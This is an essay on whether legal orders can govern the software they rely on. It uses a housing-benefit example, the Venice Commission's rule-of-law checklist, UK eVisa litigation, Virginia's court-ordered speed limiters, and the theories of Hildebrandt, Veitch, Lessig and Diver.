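# The Meta-Rule of Law and the Digital Rule of Law: Whether Legal Orders Can Govern the Technologies They Depend On

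## What the rule of law requires

The rule of law requires that people in power act under public, general and stable law, that this law bind them as well as those they govern, and that courts can enforce it against them. The *digital rule of law* applies these requirements to power exercised through software, such as programs that calculate a tax bill, select a welfare claim for investigation or refuse a licence. Public bodies now use such systems to store and apply much of their law, so a legal order depends on technology that it is also supposed to control. One response is the *meta-rule of law*, the legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas's term for rule-of-law principles expressed in logic, algorithms or computer languages.

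Whether law can govern the software it relies on depends partly on what the rule of law requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the basic requirement is that people in authority use their power within a framework of well-established public norms, not ad hoc or based on their own preferences. Philosophers disagree about much of what it requires beyond that.

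Suppose a tenant applies to her local council for housing benefit, a payment towards the rent. Three weeks later the council refuses in a two-line letter, on the grounds that her income is above the limit. What would have to be true for that refusal to respect the rule of law?

### Form, procedure and rights

The formal account concerns the rule behind the letter. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, drew up the best-known version in the 1960s, and Jeremy Waldron's *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* sets out its eight requirements. The income limit must be a general rule, not a decision about this one tenant (generality). The authorities must have published it (publicity), and before she applied (prospectivity). She must be able to understand it (intelligibility). It must not contradict another rule of the scheme (consistency), require anything impossible of her, such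 as a payslip from an employer that no longer exists (practicability), or change every few weeks (stability). The official who wrote the letter must have applied the published limit, not some other figure (congruence).

Defenders of this list argue that it protects people's freedom and dignity. The economist Friedrich Hayek valued general rules fixed in advance because they make the state predictable, which he thought was necessary for people to be free. Fuller appealed to dignity, arguing that to judge someone by a secret or retrospective law is to show indifference to their "powers of self-determination". He also suspected that meeting these formal requirements helps keep laws from being unjust, since even perverted regimes show "a certain hesitancy about writing cruelties, intolerances, and inhumanities into law". Waldron reports that this last idea has proved very controversial.

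In 1977, Joseph Raz kept close to the formal account but added independent judges, fair and open hearings, and easily accessible courts. He often justified these additions on formal grounds, arguing for example that litigants can be guided by the law only if judges apply it correctly. Raz also insisted on separating the rule of law from democracy, human rights and social justice. He compared it to sharpness, which is a virtue in a knife however its owner uses it.

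Now suppose that all eight requirements seem to be met, but the council counted a loan from the tenant's brother as income. Whether the money was a loan is a question of fact, and whether a loan counts as income is a question of law. The form of the rule does not ensure that anyone asks either question. If the official has misapplied the limit, congruence has failed, and no one will find out until somebody listens to the tenant.

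Waldron observes that people who demand the rule of law are seldom asking for clearer statutes. In Pakistan they wanted to stop an unelected government from dismissing judges, and advocates for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay wanted hearings. He therefore adds a list of procedural requirements to Fuller's list. Government should impose no penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone except through a procedure with ten features. An impartial tribunal must act on evidence and argument, under a legally trained judge who is independent of the rest of government. The person affected has a right to counsel and time to prepare, to be present, to confront witnesses, to an assurance that the government gathered its evidence properly, to offer evidence of her own and to argue about what the law means. The tribunal must give reasons that respond to what she said, and she must have some right of appeal.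 Waldron would not call something a legal system if it lacked courts that hold hearings of this kind.

The cost of holding trials is a stronger objection to Waldron's full list than to its core. A council that decides thousands of housing benefit claims cannot hold a trial over each, but it can settle most of them on paper and still owe a hearing to the tenant who disputes one. Waldron calls his list a preliminary sketch, and he has detention in mind more than rent. Fuller warned lawyers against their urge to "judicialize" every function of government, and thought adjudication a poor way to allocate economic resources, which is what a housing benefit does.

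The substantive account adds rights. Waldron's sample list includes respect for private property, a ban on torture, a presumption of liberty and democratic enfranchisement. Suppose the housing scheme excludes tenants of one ethnic group under a clear, published rule, and gives a scrupulous hearing to anyone who disputes being a member. On a strictly formal or procedural view, the law is wicked but the rule of law may be intact, whereas on the substantive view the rule of law has already failed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, takes the substantive view. Its *Rule of Law Checklist* (2016) says that without access to human rights the rule of law would be "an empty shell".

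Putting rights into the definition is a problem because people disagree about which rights belong there. John Locke held that no government may take a person's property without consent, and a taxpayer who objects to funding the tenant's benefit could cite him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, including property in the rule of law brings in every dispute about who may own what. Waldron is less hostile to the substantive view than he once was, but he still wants the formal elements to keep their own importance. That seems right for practical purposes, because someone who asks only whether the ethnic exclusion is unjust may never check whether the council applied its own income limit.

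### Rule by law, and rules about rules

A government can satisfy most of Fuller's list while using law as a tool that does not bind it. This is called *rule by law*. Suppose parliament passes a clear, public, prospective statute that bars courts from hearing complaints against the housing agency. Every refusal has a legal basis and every tenant must obey, but nobody can hold the agency to its own limit. In 2016 the Venice Commission warned against a "purely formalistic concept" of the rule of law, which requires only that law authorise what an official does, and it classed "Rule by Law" among the distorted interpretations of it.

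A rough test of the rule of law is whether the government can lose in court. The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson alarmed his fellow Marxists by calling the rule of law an unqualified human good. Part of his evidence, which Waldron quotes, was that the rulers he studied had sometimes "retired from the courts defeated". Software does not change the test, but it may make the test harder to apply. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha discusses this danger as algorithmic rule by law.

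Whether a government can lose depends on what the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called *secondary rules*. Hart described law as a union of primary rules, which tell people how to behave, and secondary rules, which govern how primary rules are made, changed and applied in disputes. The rule that the council must pay tenants below the limit is primary. The rules that an act of parliament counts as law, that a minister may alter the limit by regulation, and that a tribunal may decide whether the council broke the primary rule are secondary. Waldron complains that Hart defined courts by their output alone, so that a secret session with one party absent would count as adjudication if it produced an authoritative ruling. Hart's distinction is still useful once the agency has put its limit into a program, because there are then two versions of the limit, and rules are needed to settle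 which one counts, who may alter the program and who decides whether it is wrong. In its wider sense, the meta-rule of law consists of principles for settling these questions.

### Three kinds of software

How hard it is to hold a program to the income limit depends a good deal on how it works. An *automated decision system* is any software that makes or materially shapes a decision about a person, and the term covers very different designs.

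A *rule-based system* follows instructions written by people. It reads the fields of a form (income, rent, number of children) and produces an amount or a refusal. One rule might be to refuse any application where monthly income exceeds the limit. Anyone who knows the programming language can compare the text of that rule with the text of the statute, provided the agency lets them see the code. This may be slow in an old system with many lines of code.

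A *machine-learning system* derives its rule from past cases instead of having a person write it. Developers supply records of cases whose outcomes they know, such as claims in which inspectors later did or did not find an error. A training procedure then adjusts a set of numbers until the system's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The trained system gives each new claim a score or a label, such as "high risk of error". The numbers are the rule in the sense that they determine which output follows from each input. People can read the rule when there are only a few numbers, as in a short table of points, but when there are millions, even an expert who can see them all may be unable to put the rule into words. The expert can then only experiment, for example by changing the tenant's age or postcode, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the score changes.

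A *language model* is a machine-learning system that takes in text and generates text piece by piece, using patterns from an enormous body of writing. Unlike the other two systems, which work from a form, it can take in the tenant's rambling letter about her brother's loan and draft a reply. But it may answer the same letter differently on a second run, or react to a change of wording that makes no legal difference. Anyone can read the agency's instructions to the model, since they are in ordinary language, but they are one more input to the model, not the rule it follows. Any reasons the model gives for a refusal are also output, and they may be legally sound without describing how the refusal came about.

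Agencies can chain these designs. A language model might extract an income figure from the bank statements and pass it to a rule-based calculator. If the model, whose workings no one can read, counted the loan as income, that could determine the outcome of the tenant's case even though the calculator matched the statute perfectly.

### Two meanings of "digital rule of law"

European writers mostly use "digital rule of law" to mean that law should limit the power digital systems give their owners over people, as it limits any other power. Some writers, notably in China, also use the phrase to mean nearly the reverse, that digital power should be used to serve law. In this second sense, achievements of the digital rule of law include online courts, platforms that record each step an official takes, and programs that flag judgments out of line with earlier ones.

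In the tenant's case, restraint means that she can contest what the program did. Harnessing might mean using a program to compare the council's refusals with the published limit and identify officials who depart from it, which would serve Fuller's requirement of congruence. The two meanings can therefore support each other, but they diverge when the software does not constrain everyone. A system that makes every junior official follow instructions strengthens the rule of law only if law also binds the people who write the instructions; otherwise it is an efficient means of rule by law.

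Europe and China also do not fall neatly on opposite sides of this difference. *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) is mainly about restraint, but in it the Venice Commission accepts that digital technology can make courts more efficient and help guarantee people's rights.

### The Venice Commission's checklist, 2016 and 2025

The Checklist is the nearest thing Europe has to an agreed specification of the rule of law. It is soft law, a non-binding list of questions for parliaments, governments, civil society and international bodies to ask about a country's legal order. The Commission assesses a country only when asked for an opinion. Still, the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the EU both refer to the Checklist.

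In March 2016 the Venice Commission grouped its questions about the rule of law under five benchmarks. Public bodies must act within the law (legality), and people must be able to find out what the law is and rely on it (legal certainty). Officials must not abuse their powers, the law must treat people equally, and anyone with a grievance must be able to get a fair hearing from an independent court (access to justice). The questions reflect all three philosophical accounts. Fuller would have asked whether lawmakers write laws "in an intelligible manner". Whether authorities must give adequate reasons, and whether people can challenge them in court for failing to do so, are questions that fit Waldron's account, while non-discrimination belongs to the account based on rights. The Commission discussed digital technology chiefly in a closing chapter on particular challenges, as a problem of personal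 data and surveillance. It was concerned more with what the state might learn about people than with what a machine might decide about them. On private power, it asked about bodies that had taken over traditionally public tasks, such as prisons and health care.

The December 2025 revision adds two benchmarks, checks and balances and constitutional review, largely in response to attacks on courts since 2016. It also no longer treats technology separately. Verfassungsblog's *Keeping Up with Changing Times* (2026) notes that the Venice Commission deliberately spread the subject across the benchmarks. Under legality, the Commission now asks whether the law sets out procedures for authorising public bodies to use AI, and whether independent authorities have the powers and resources to check that those bodies comply. Under legal certainty, people should know that an AI tool is taking the decision,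 be confident that its output is consistent with the law, and be able to foresee the outcomes it may produce. Under abuse of power, the Commission asks whether the person gets an explanation, who answers for a mistake, and which parts of the decision the authority left to the system and which to a human. Under equality, it traces bias to data, models and design, and also to the official who confirms what a biased system recommends. Parliaments may use AI if they tell the public, but it must not replace democratic deliberation.

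The Commission asks these questions about "AI systems" in general, regardless of how they are designed. But a rule-based calculator can easily meet the demand for foreseeable outcomes, while a language model may be unable to meet it. An agency might even argue that its plain if-then program is not AI, in which case only the older, general questions about reasons and review would apply.

The Commission's position on explanation contains a related tension. It holds that people can complain to the authorities only if they receive the system's reasons in a form they can understand. Yet the definition of explainability that it borrows from the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention is "subject to technical feasibility", and where a system treats people unequally, the Commission asks it to account for its output "as far as possible". It is unclear whether the duty to explain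 lapses when no one can explain a system, or whether the authority must then do without the system. The first reading would let the choice of technology set the limits of the law. The Commission's argument about complaints favours the second, but the Commission does not say so outright.

The Commission is stricter about courts. Judges may use AI for legal research or for sorting evidence, but a fully automated judgment "should not be allowed", and a person should be able to challenge the decision to adopt the system, its design, its use in their case and the recommendation it made there. For administrative decisions, which are the kind most people receive, the Commission asks for human oversight and a clear division of labour but does not call for a similar ban. A fully automated letter to the tenant would therefore not necessarily fail the Checklist.

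The largest change concerns private power. The 2016 Checklist covered companies that had taken on a public task. The 2025 text covers "major concentrations of power, whatever their origins", including firms to which no state ever delegated anything. Under it, online platforms with significant social impact should have to assess and reduce the risks they pose to human rights, supervised by independent regulators whose decisions courts can review. Companies that supply AI should face risk assessments before they sell systems that could undermine the rule of law, and oversight by a body with investigative powers and its own staff and money. If the council bought its benefits software from such a company, the tenant can now ask whether the council or the supplier is responsible for counting her brother's loan as income.

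## How law depends on its technologies

Lawyers rarely think of text as a technology, as the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt points out in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*. She argues that independent courts, legal certainty and the ability to contest a decision all grew out of the way written law works. If she is right, a legal order that moves its rules into software cannot assume it will keep these features.

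### From the printed page to the court

Hildebrandt starts with the difference between speech and writing. A village chief who gives an order aloud can correct anyone who misunderstands it, but a legislature is not there when people read its printed statutes. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, from a research project on computational law built around Hildebrandt's work, describes the distance that writing creates between authors and readers. Print carries the text to strangers far away, and the text outlasts its authors, since an election may replace the legislature that passed it. Either way, the authors lose control over how readers interpret the words.

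Readers then disagree about whether "income" covers the loan that the housing benefit tenant had from her brother, and neither she nor the council can ask the legislature to settle it. They also cannot give the word any meaning they like, because the text would then mean nothing. They have to argue from the wording, the rest of the scheme and earlier decisions. Hildebrandt therefore counts the ambiguity of legal language as a strength. It lets the tenant argue for her own reading, and it lets a statute apply to circumstances that the legislature never thought of.

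Such an argument could go on forever, so someone needs the authority to end it. Whoever does so decides what "income" means for this tenant and, since similar cases call for similar treatment, for later ones too. If the legislature or the council had the last word, it would be judging its own case. Hildebrandt finds this concern behind Montesquieu's description of the judge as the mouth of the law, which people often quote as a call for mechanical judging. She follows the Dutch legal historian Schönfeld, who pointed to an older maxim that called the king the mouth of the law. On that reading, Montesquieu was moving the role from the ruler to the judge.

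This leads to an independent court where both sides can argue and whose rulings both must obey. By legal certainty, Hildebrandt also means that people can predict how officials will treat them, because a court will settle what the text means, and that they can contest a reading before the court settles it. A government has moved from rule by law towards the rule of law when it has to accept readings of its own statutes that it did not choose.

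Hildebrandt argues that print "afforded" the rule of law but did not cause it. This is her answer to the historical objection that Roman jurists argued over handwritten texts long before printing, and that many governments with printing presses have had no court that could restrain them. She borrows the term from the psychologist James Gibson, for whom an affordance is what an environment offers the animal that lives in it. Print created an opportunity for independent courts, but people still had to build them and ensure that legal protection did not depend on the state's willingness to protect.

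That answer saves the argument but weakens it, because the argument no longer shows that the rule of law needs print. It still supports a warning that lawyers' existing techniques may not suit every new technology. *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (Hildebrandt, 2016) criticises lawyers for assuming that these techniques are flexible enough. They developed around texts that people could read and dispute, and it is an open question whether people can do the same with software.

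### When the entry makes the right

Legal texts can change people's rights as well as record them. Hildebrandt points out, for example, that registering a deed makes the buyer the owner. States now keep many of their registers as databases, so software has become part of how people acquire and lose rights.

In England and Wales, under section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002, registering a person as the owner of land makes them its legal owner, even if ownership would not otherwise have passed to them. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) give the example of a forged transfer. If a fraudster forges a homeowner's signature and the registry enters the buyer as proprietor, the buyer holds the legal title. Unlike an error in most records, this one changes who legally owns the land, so the original homeowner no longer has legal title even if she can produce the old deeds.

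Parliament gave the entry this force and also limited it. Colby, in *Land registration in retrospect*, explains that registered titles are not indefeasible. Courts can rectify the register and restore the priority of an interest wrongly removed from it. Estates Gazette describes an owner who had lost his legal title through fraud and asked a court to put him back on the register under a provision of the Act for correcting mistakes. A claim like his needs something outside the register, such as evidence of the fraud, and a court with the power to act on it.

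On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack knocked offline a set of registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice. The Security Service of Ukraine suspected Russian military intelligence. The data survived, so owners did not lose their homes, but the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) reports that no one could buy, sell or grant a long lease of real property without access to the real estate register. This lasted about a month, until the ministry announced on 20 January 2025 that the remaining critical registers were back.

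Some legal work continued without the databases. Officials recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Notaries also kept working, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack* reports that the ministry allowed five business days for recording what they had done during the outage. Paper could replace the database where the law needed proof that something had happened, but not where the entry itself transferred the right.

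British immigration records raise a different problem, because a person can have the right to live in the country without having a record of it. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* (2026) recounts that the physical immigration documents of millions of UK residents expired on 31 December 2024. The eVisa, an online record that the Home Office maintains, replaced them. It shows that a person has permission to live in the country but does not create that permission. But since 2014 a set of laws often called the "hostile environment" has penalised employers and landlords who take on people without permission, so both ask for proof before they offer anyone a job or a flat.

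Sometimes permission to stay in the UK arises without any official deciding to grant it. Under section 3C of the Immigration Act 1971, a migrant who applies in time to extend her stay automatically keeps her existing permission until the Home Office decides and any appeal is over. The Home Office put the number of people in this position at 370,015 in 2019. In the Court of Appeal's *Refugee and Migrant Forum of Essex and London* (2025), Sir Nicholas Underhill explained that those without an eVisa had no easy way to show that they were in the UK lawfully.

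According to the law report by ICLR, a publisher of English case law, the court found that no physical document can show immediately whether such permission is still current, because that requires a live online record. The court saw no reason to think that Parliament had such records in mind when it created the status in 1999. The dependence on software is therefore more than an administrative convenience, since Parliament unintentionally created a right that can be proved immediately only with a database.

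When the digital record of a person's right fails, the person still has the right, but others may refuse to act on it. In *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), the claimants' eVisa accounts showed wrong information or locked them out, for six months in one case and nine in the other. Computer Weekly reports that neither could claim the benefits they were entitled to during that time. The Administrative Court accepted that such failures can affect a person's job, bank account, tenancy, free health care and driving licence. It still upheld the Home Office's refusal to issue any other proof, because the regulations allowed electronic documents and people could legitimately disagree about whether a back-up was needed.

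It is hard to know how often the records fail. The Home Office corrected 64,778 errors reported through its online form between September 2025 and May 2026, according to *eVisa Problems* (2026) by the3million, a migrant support organisation. The organisation's own cases come from people who chose to report a problem, but this count is the government's. It excludes errors that went unreported or uncorrected.

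Some of the errors involve the system confusing one person's record with another's. VisasNews' *Woman stranded in Spain after UK eVisa mixes her up with twin* describes a UK resident of eight years whose status the system had linked to her identical twin. Kaelynn Narita, writing for the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, reports that a woman lost a job after the system merged her record with her husband's.

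### The circularity argument

These failures suggest a broader worry about whether law can control the software it uses. The following reconstruction of that worry is not any one author's wording.

1. Law acts only through media. Someone has to record a rule, communicate it and apply it, and each of these takes speech, paper, software or some other medium.
2. Software is now among these media, and for some legal acts it is the only one.
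3. To govern a thing, a legal order must be able to state a norm for it, detect a breach of that norm and correct the breach.
4. Where the thing is software that the legal order itself uses, all three may run through that same software.
5. If they do, control of the software depends on the software, and is liable to fail when the software fails.
6. In such cases, therefore, the legal order does not reliably govern the software.

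Suppose the tenant's council keeps its working copy of the income limit only as a line in its benefits program. The council learns of errors only from a report the program generates, and it can pay only tenants the program approves. If someone enters the wrong limit, the program will check each refusal against that limit, and the report will show no error. A manager who spots the mistake still cannot pay the tenant until the program approves the payment.

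The first three premises are hard to deny, but they were equally true of parchment. Law still governed the clerks and printers it relied on, more or less, although someone could have argued from the same premises that it never could. A forged deed is a failure in the medium of text, and courts used text to deal with it, detecting forgeries by comparing documents and correcting them by writing new ones. Relying on text to correct text did little harm because many people could keep and write texts themselves. The tenant, the council and the court can each own a copy of the statute, and each can write down an objection to another's reading of it.

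One organisation controls a central database, and a migrant cannot write her objection into it. Hildebrandt has this in mind when she insists that people's ability to push back must not depend on the goodwill of those who develop or use the software. So the argument depends mostly on premise 4, especially the word "all".

### A-legality

Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, takes a bleaker view in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), arguing that AI is starting to move beyond the reach of law altogether. He takes the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that existing legal categories cannot classify. Unlike an illegal act, an a-legal act does not breach a norm, because the norm cannot be made to apply to it.

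Technology companies say that copying text and music from the internet to train AI models is lawful, and copyright holders say it is illegal, but both sides assume that the law applies. Veitch calls this stage "venture legalism", by analogy with venture capitalism, because companies use the law to take large risks for large returns. He thinks it would be futile to apply legal norms to what a trained system then does by itself, because the system is not a legal person, legal ideas of intention and responsibility do not fit it, and no sanction will deter it.

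He argues that states that build such systems into their basic functions will lose the ability to supervise those functions. He expects authoritarian states to do no better than democracies, since no one can frighten an AI agent or win its loyalty.

Veitch also challenges the contrast that Hildebrandt and others draw between text, which people can dispute, and code, which simply runs. He argues that every legal order rests on some norms that no one inside it can dispute. A supreme court cannot question its own authority to decide a case without risking its supremacy, and people who go to court have to argue in legal terms. In this respect, he writes, law "functions exactly like code". He thinks this framework also shields economic power from challenge, so it is a mistake to look to law to restrain the AI industry.

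Veitch considers the objection that law has reformed itself before. English law, for example, let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence until the 1990s. He answers that a comparable change for AI may be possible, but it would require giving up property, individual legal personality and other things that make modern law what it is.

### What a legal order can change from within

The horse is a poor example for Veitch. Horses can't understand statutes, but the law governs them well enough by making their keepers answer for the damage they do. Similarly, a court doesn't need to deter the council's benefits program, because it can order the council to reconsider the tenant's claim, correct the program or stop using it. Veitch's argument is stronger where there is no keeper, and he points to AI agents that run on blockchains and move money and computing power without an operator's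 involvement. That may well be a real gap in the law, but land registers, visa databases and benefits programs all have identifiable owners whom a court can reach.

Some of his other evidence shows unwillingness to regulate more than inability. The EU left military, defence and national security uses out of its AI Act, and trade secrets law helps suppliers hide how their systems work. Legislators made those choices and could reverse them. Veitch also quotes Hayek's warning that law can legalise arbitrary action. The eVisa ruling is uncomfortably close to an example, since the judge acknowledged real hardship and found the policy lawful. The distinction may not matter to the tenant, but inability and unwillingness call for different remedies, and only inability would show that law cannot govern software.

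The claim about foundations is also too weak to support Veitch's conclusion. A court can question a particular rule that is causing trouble, even though it cannot question every rule at once. Courts and parliaments routinely interpret and amend the rules they work under, using what Hart called secondary rules. The Home Office began issuing eVisas under its general administrative powers, with no statutory basis, and regulations provided for them only from March 2025. Although that was late, regulations that permit an electronic document can also require a back-up for it.

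Even the marital rape example counts against Veitch's argument. The reform ended a centuries-old immunity and left property and legal personality intact. He would have to explain why a duty to, say, keep a paper record or let an auditor test a program would destroy them.

These rules do not help if every attempt to use them has to pass through the faulty system. Depending on a system prevents the law from controlling it only when no *independent channel* is left. Such a channel is a way to state a rule, or detect or correct a breach of it, that does not run through the system and that the system's operator cannot simply close. The High Court served as one in *R (FD) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). FD, a Jamaican man who came to Britain in 1993, had lost his permanent residence after a serious criminal conviction. In December 2024 the Home Office mistakenly told him that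 he had it, and his new eVisa confirmed that he was "settled". He went to Turkey for a short holiday in September 2025. The Home Office stopped him from boarding his flight home, and a few days later it removed the eVisa without notice.

The judge looked beyond the record. If he had treated it as conclusive, FD would have been settled only until an official deleted the entry. He considered the Home Office's email, FD's immigration history, and the counter-terrorism statute behind the decision to keep him off the flight. He quashed that decision and the removal of the eVisa, because FD posed no terrorist threat and had relied on what the Home Office told him. He also let the Home Office correct its original mistake, so FD could come back but not as a permanent resident. The court identified the legal rule, the breach and the remedy without relying on the database.

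A record outside the system helps only if the person who has to act on it will accept it. The Home Office sends people a letter or email when it grants permission, but the3million quotes a traveller whose airline would neither accept the email nor call the support line for carriers.

It also has to work in time. FD was still abroad when the court ruled in mid-December. In *BSC*, the judge noted that the Home Office had fixed some errors only after people sued or threatened to, though it then did so fairly quickly. The courts therefore gave people a way to get errors fixed, at least if they could get a lawyer. For others, the usual route was a form on the Home Office's own website.

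Whether law can govern a piece of software therefore depends on whether someone can state a norm for it, detect a breach and correct it, with an independent channel for each. A system may meet one of these conditions and fail another. The norm for an eVisa is simply that the record should match the holder's permission. A holder who can log in will often see that it does not, but getting it corrected is difficult. When a program scores benefit claims for risk, an official might be able to override a bad score in a minute, but the claimant may never find out that she received one.

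## How software rules differ from legal rules

Some software, such as a land register or an eVisa system, records what people are entitled to do, while other software controls what they are physically able to do. Since 1 July 2026, judges in Virginia can order people convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding to install a device that keeps their car within the speed limit, as Boleman reports in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026). Police officers and the device enforce the same limit, so comparing them shows what changes when software enforces a legal rule.

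### One speed limit, enforced in two ways

Suppose a driver passes a 45 mph sign at 60. She has broken the law, but nothing happens to her unless an officer or a camera catches her. The officer may let her off with a warning. If he writes a ticket, she can pay it or go to court, where she can dispute the reading, say that a tree hid the sign, or explain why she was in a hurry. Any enforcement comes after she has broken the rule, and several people have to decide what the rule means in her case.

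The speed-limiting device uses GPS and a digital map to work out the legal limit for the road, and it cuts acceleration before the car passes a set threshold, according to NCSL's *Hard Stops for Super Speeders* (2026). WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration. When the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, an alarm sounded and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

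There is a good case for capping speed in the car itself, because a cap works even if the driver has no intention of obeying the law and no officer is around. Patrick Kepp, a Maryland police lieutenant, lost his legs after a crash in 2023 with a 19-year-old who was driving at 162 mph and whom the police already knew. A fine could not undo that injury. Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge, asked what happens on the day a speeder's licence suspension ends.

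For a driver ordered to install a speed limiter, a ban on tampering has in practice replaced the ban on speeding. She can still disobey, but she has to bypass the device to do it. The Code of Virginia requires approved devices to record every attempt to bypass them, and WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025) reports that tampering can bring up to twelve months in jail.

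Anyone can read a road sign, and a lawyer can photograph it a week later. The device works from a copy of the limit in a map, which somebody has to keep up to date. If the county raises the limit on a road from 25 to 45 mph and nobody updates the map, the device still holds the car to 25. The driver may notice only that the car won't go any faster. As with the council's income limit, the rule then exists in two versions, and almost nobody can see the one that binds the driver.

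The difference in who interprets a rule is clearest in emergencies. In *Digisprudence* (2022), Laurence Diver, a legal scholar and former web developer, gives the example of a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital. Diver points out that even a strict speed limit lets someone hear her excuse before punishing her. Lawmakers who rely on a device have to deal with the emergency in advance. Under Washington State's scheme, which starts in 2029, drivers will be able to override the speed limiter three times a month, according to Route Fifty's *Washington to rein in fast drivers with speed limiters* (2025). The device can't distinguish a medical emergency from being late for work, so it will refuse a fourth override that month even in an emergency. The Washington State Legislature also exempted people who drive an employer's vehicle during working hours, but the exemption doesn't cover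 a vehicle that one driver uses only to commute.

Under a vaguer standard in Virginia's code, approved devices must not "impede the safe operation of the motor vehicle". This standard is as open as any a judge would apply, but the officials who certify the devices and the engineers who build them have to decide what "safe operation" means before the driver has her emergency, and without hearing from her.

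### Code that regulates

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the general idea famous. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) argued that the internet's software and hardware regulate people's behaviour just as governments do. The internet's basic protocols moved data without identifying the sender or the content. This made it hard for governments to stop news getting out of East Timor and for Germany to suppress Nazi propaganda, although no legislature had voted for either result.

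Lessig rejected the view, common at the time, that the internet was by nature free from control. He argued that engineers could add layers that identified users and labelled content, and that companies were already building them. Depending on its design, an age-checking system could confirm only that a user is an adult, or it could reveal everything on her identity card. Because people make these design choices, he wanted the public to have a say in them, and he wanted constitutional values to limit what the market produces as well as what Congress enacts.

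"Code is law" became the slogan for this view, but it is easily taken too literally, since Lessig classed code as architecture. He listed architecture as one of four things that regulate people, along with law, social norms and markets. On the road, a speed bump is a piece of architecture that slows drivers down without being a law, as social disapproval from a passenger and the market price of petrol also do.

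The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses a narrower term, *technological management*, for design that makes unwanted conduct impossible instead of forbidding it. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses one of his examples, which involves golf carts. A club that penalises members for driving carts off the path has to catch them doing it. If the club switches to GPS-controlled carts that cannot leave the path, it no longer needs the rule. Brownsword concludes that the members are no longer subject to a norm. A norm tells people what they ought to do and leaves them to decide whether to do it, whereas the new carts determine what they can do.

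Hildebrandt prefers to say that technology has a normativity of its own, which may be weak or strong. She would call an alarm that sounds at 45 mph regulative, because the driver can ignore it. A speed cap is constitutive, because it determines which actions the driver can take at all.

### Code-driven and data-driven law

Hildebrandt also distinguishes between two ways of bringing software into law. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) defines code-driven law as legal norms or policies that someone has written in computer code. The speed cap is an example. Data-driven law uses patterns in existing material, for instance to predict how a court will rule. The two can work together. In one of her examples, an insurance contract raises a driver's premium once her car detects a certain level of fatigue. A machine-learning system may estimate how tired she is, but a person decided in advance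 what level of fatigue raises the premium.

To put a norm into code, a programmer must formalise it, restating it in the form "if this, then that", and remove its ambiguities. A legislature can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed and let courts work out what is reasonable in fog, but a programmer has to choose a number. Choosing 30 mph interprets the norm, and because the program runs on that number, the choice also settles how the norm applies to every driver, however thick the fog. Hildebrandt describes this when she writes that code-driven law will "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". With text-driven law, the legislature, officials and courts do these jobs separately, and each can check the others.

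Programmers can add more conditions (fog at night, fog on a hill), but Hildebrandt doubts that they will ever cover every situation, since they cannot foresee what people will do. She writes that code "freezes the future" and also "scales the past" by applying the lessons of earlier decisions to circumstances they may not fit.

### Computational legalism

Diver takes this further with the idea of *computational legalism*. Legalism, in his strong sense, is the attitude that people should follow rules as they find them, without asking whether the rules make sense or whether anyone had the right to impose them. People in a legal system can reject that attitude. He notes in a summary for COHUBICOL that even under a tyranny, there is a gap between the text of a rule and what people do about it, which lets them interpret the rule or disobey it. Code closes or narrows that gap, though its designers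 usually have no sinister intent.

Software rules differ from legal rules mainly because of what Diver calls "ruleishness". A program runs if and only if its conditions are met exactly, and it can respond only to conditions its designer thought to include. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Zenon Bańkowski, in which a library lends ebooks that delete themselves on the due date. A human librarian might have given more time to a student who fell ill before her exams. Diver adds that code is often opaque to the people it governs, takes effect immediately, is hard to change after release, and may govern many people at once. Private companies write much of it, outside the procedures that make legislation legitimate.

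Designers can counter these tendencies. A speed camera photographs a speeding ambulance like any other speeding vehicle, but a person can review the picture and cancel the fine. The whole process could technically be automated, but people keep a human reviewer because they care about more than detecting speed.

Diver therefore lists features that code should have if it is to regulate people legitimately. The right-hand column of the table below illustrates them using the speed cap.

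| Feature | What it counters | What it might mean for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Rigid rules, instant effect, resistance to change | She can override the cap |
| Transparency of origin, purpose and operation | Opacity, and rigid rules whose source is hidden | She can find out who made the device, what it is for and which limit it is applying |
| Delay | Instant effect | A warning comes before the car loses power |
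| Oversight | Resistance to change after release | Someone outside the company can order a correction to the map |
| Contestability | All of the above | She can take a record of what the device did to court |

Diver wants designers to ask whether a restriction is necessary at all and, if it is, whether a reminder or an adjustable default would be enough. Giving users a choice does not mean giving them endless settings, which most people leave alone. The stricter the design, the more justification it needs. By that test, a hard speed cap is fairly easy to defend for someone convicted of driving at over 100 mph, since the ordinary prohibition has already failed to stop her. It would be harder to defend for every new car.

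Diver cares most about contestability, which depends on evidence. His example is Horizon, the accounting software of the British Post Office. When Horizon reported a shortfall at a branch, it cut off the sub-postmaster's access to the relevant logs. The courts presumed that the computer was working properly, and the sub-postmasters who could have shown otherwise no longer had the evidence to do so. More than 900 of them were wrongfully convicted. A speed cap that logs only the driver's attempts to tamper with it would have the same bias. The driver also needs a record of what limit it applied and where.

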